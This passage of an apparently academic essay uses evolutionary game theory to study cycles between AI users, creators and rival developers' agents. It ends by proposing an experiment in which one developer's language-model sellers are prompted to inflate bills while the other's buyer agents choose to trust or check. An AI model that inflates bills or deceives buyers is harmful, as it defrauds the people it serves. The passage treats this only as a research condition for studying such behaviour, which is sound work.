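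*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models AI safety with two populations, users and creators, whose strategies can cycle. Creators make safe or unsafe products. Users adopt every product, adopt none, follow reliable but costly media, or follow free media whose recommendations are random. The table gives the payoffs, users first, for one setting in which the strategies cycle. It omits users who follow random recommendations, because they soon disappear.

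| | Creator safe | Creator unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **User adopts everything** | 0.40, 0.20 | −0.80, 0.40 |
| **User follows reliable media** | 0.31, 0.16 | −0.13, 0.04 |
| **User adopts nothing** | 0, −0.20 | 0, 0 |

The top two rows are a version of the checking game. When most products are safe, users save money by not consulting the media. Creators then earn more by cutting safety, which makes reliable information worth paying for again. These two rows have a mixed equilibrium, with about 88 percent of creators making safe products and 38 percent of users adopting every product.

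The loop exists only if the media make safety worthwhile for creators. Reliable media recommend 90 percent of safe products and 10 percent of unsafe ones. Adoption is worth 0.4 to a creator, so safety raises a creator's payoff from users who follow the media by (0.9 − 0.1) × 0.4 = 0.32. If making products safe reduced creators' payoff by more than that, they would always do better with unsafe ones.

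The bottom row adds a bad norm, in which users adopt nothing and creators make only unsafe products. It persists because creators would waste money making safe products that nobody adopts, and users are right to refuse unsafe ones. With slightly different costs, Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than a million starting states and found that 38.6 percent ended in this norm, while the rest typically kept oscillating.

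The preference graph would not have predicted those oscillations. It contains an arrow from following the media to adopting nothing when products are unsafe, so the bad norm is its only sink component. But near the mixed equilibrium, unsafe products are too rare for this arrow to matter. Users there earn about 0.26 on average, while those who adopt nothing earn 0.

The published equations multiply the standard replicator equation for each variant by an extra factor, one minus that variant's share. This factor changes only how fast each side changes, so orbits in the top two rows still close. But it could affect how many starting states end in the bad norm.

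Correia da Fonseca and colleagues also simulated 100 users and 50 creators who copied each other and sometimes switched strategies at random. These populations oscillated too, and they escaped the bad norm even when everyone started with it. They could escape because random switching brings back strategies that have disappeared.

Two populations are not enough to produce such cycles. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) models people dividing a sum of money. Proposers offer either a tenth or half, and receivers either accept any offer or insist on half. A low offer to a receiver who accepts anything is a strict equilibrium, so the model has a norm from the outset.

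Song and colleagues then add AI agents with fixed behaviour. With 100 people on each side and the strongest selection they tried, adding about 58 AI receivers that rejected low offers made both human populations fair. AI proposers that always offered half had no such effect. A developer could similarly influence a market by keeping a strict variant in use regardless of its earnings. But the model assumes that each new mutant either takes over or dies out before the next appears. It measures only the time spent in uniform states, so it could not show a cycle of mixed populations.

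### The missing combination

The table compares the studies on four conditions for observing cycles between rival developers' agents.

| Study | Separate populations | Payoffs that can cycle | Lost behaviour can return | Models from rival developers interact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cason and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | No, people |
| Xu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, people |
| Zúñiga Bolívar | No | Not found | No | No |
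| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner | No | Not found | Equation only | No |
| Tirapongprasert and colleagues | No | Not found | Equation only | No |
| Bichler and colleagues | No, single sellers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Correia da Fonseca and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the simulations | No, simulated agents |
| Song and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No, simulated agents |

The studies of selection among language models are therefore not evidence against cycling between two populations. Three types in one population could still cycle as in rock-paper-scissors, but the two replicator analyses found no such loop. In the Moran study, one attitude would have taken over in every run even if the payoffs had formed a loop, because nothing restored an attitude once it had disappeared. The results would have listed the winners without showing that another attitude could invade each of them.

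### An experiment that could find two-population cycling

A better test would begin by measuring payoffs between two developers' models. In a version of the checking game, developer A's model could run buyers' agents with prompts to trust or check, and developer B's model could run sellers' agents with prompts to bill honestly or inflate. Suppose payoffs vary between encounters with a standard deviation of 2. With 130 encounters for each of the four pairings, the standard error of the difference between two pairings' mean payoffs would be about 0.25, small enough to detect the game's smallest payoff gap of 1.

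This step might already rule out cycling. If B's model refused to inflate bills whatever its prompt said, buyers' agents would come to trust it and honest billing would persist. If the four arrows formed a loop, the researchers could start selection, drawing opponents in proportion to the other side's current shares and updating each side's shares based only on that side's payoffs.

The payoffs at each step would have to come from new encounters, because reusing the original payoff table would only solve the replicator equation again. New encounters would also show whether payoffs change with the mix of agents. The two sides should update in turn, because updating at the same time makes the swings larger.

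If each step covers 0.1 time units and each of the four variants meets 100 opponents per step, however rare it is, five cycles starting from 60 percent trust and 50 percent honesty would take about 400 steps and 160,000 encounters. Random variation in which opponents the variants meet would widen the swings by less than a fifth over that time, so a much larger change would need another explanation.

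Lost variants must be able to return, but a steady inflow of variants would distort the result by shrinking the swings. Giving every variant a minimum share of 0.1 percent avoids this problem. No share falls below 17 percent on the orbit in this example, so the minimum would have no effect unless the populations moved far from that orbit.

Experiments should start some runs near the equilibrium and others far from it, because small and large swings would keep their different sizes only if the orbits were closed. Counting laps, as Xu and colleagues did, would show whether the populations consistently cycle in the predicted direction.

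The same models should also play the terms game, where the shares are expected to settle at one of the norms. If the shares kept swinging there too, the procedure would probably be the cause. The researchers could also merge the two sides into one pool. Oprea and colleagues found that this changed how people played a similar game, but nobody knows whether it would do the same for language models. Swapping the developers' roles would show whether a result depends on which model buys and which sells.

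Model versions and prompts would have to stay fixed throughout the first phase, because changes to them could be mistaken for cycling. In a second phase, each developer's model could rewrite its own least successful prompts, to test whether redesign keeps the cycle going or ends it by producing something like verifiable terms.
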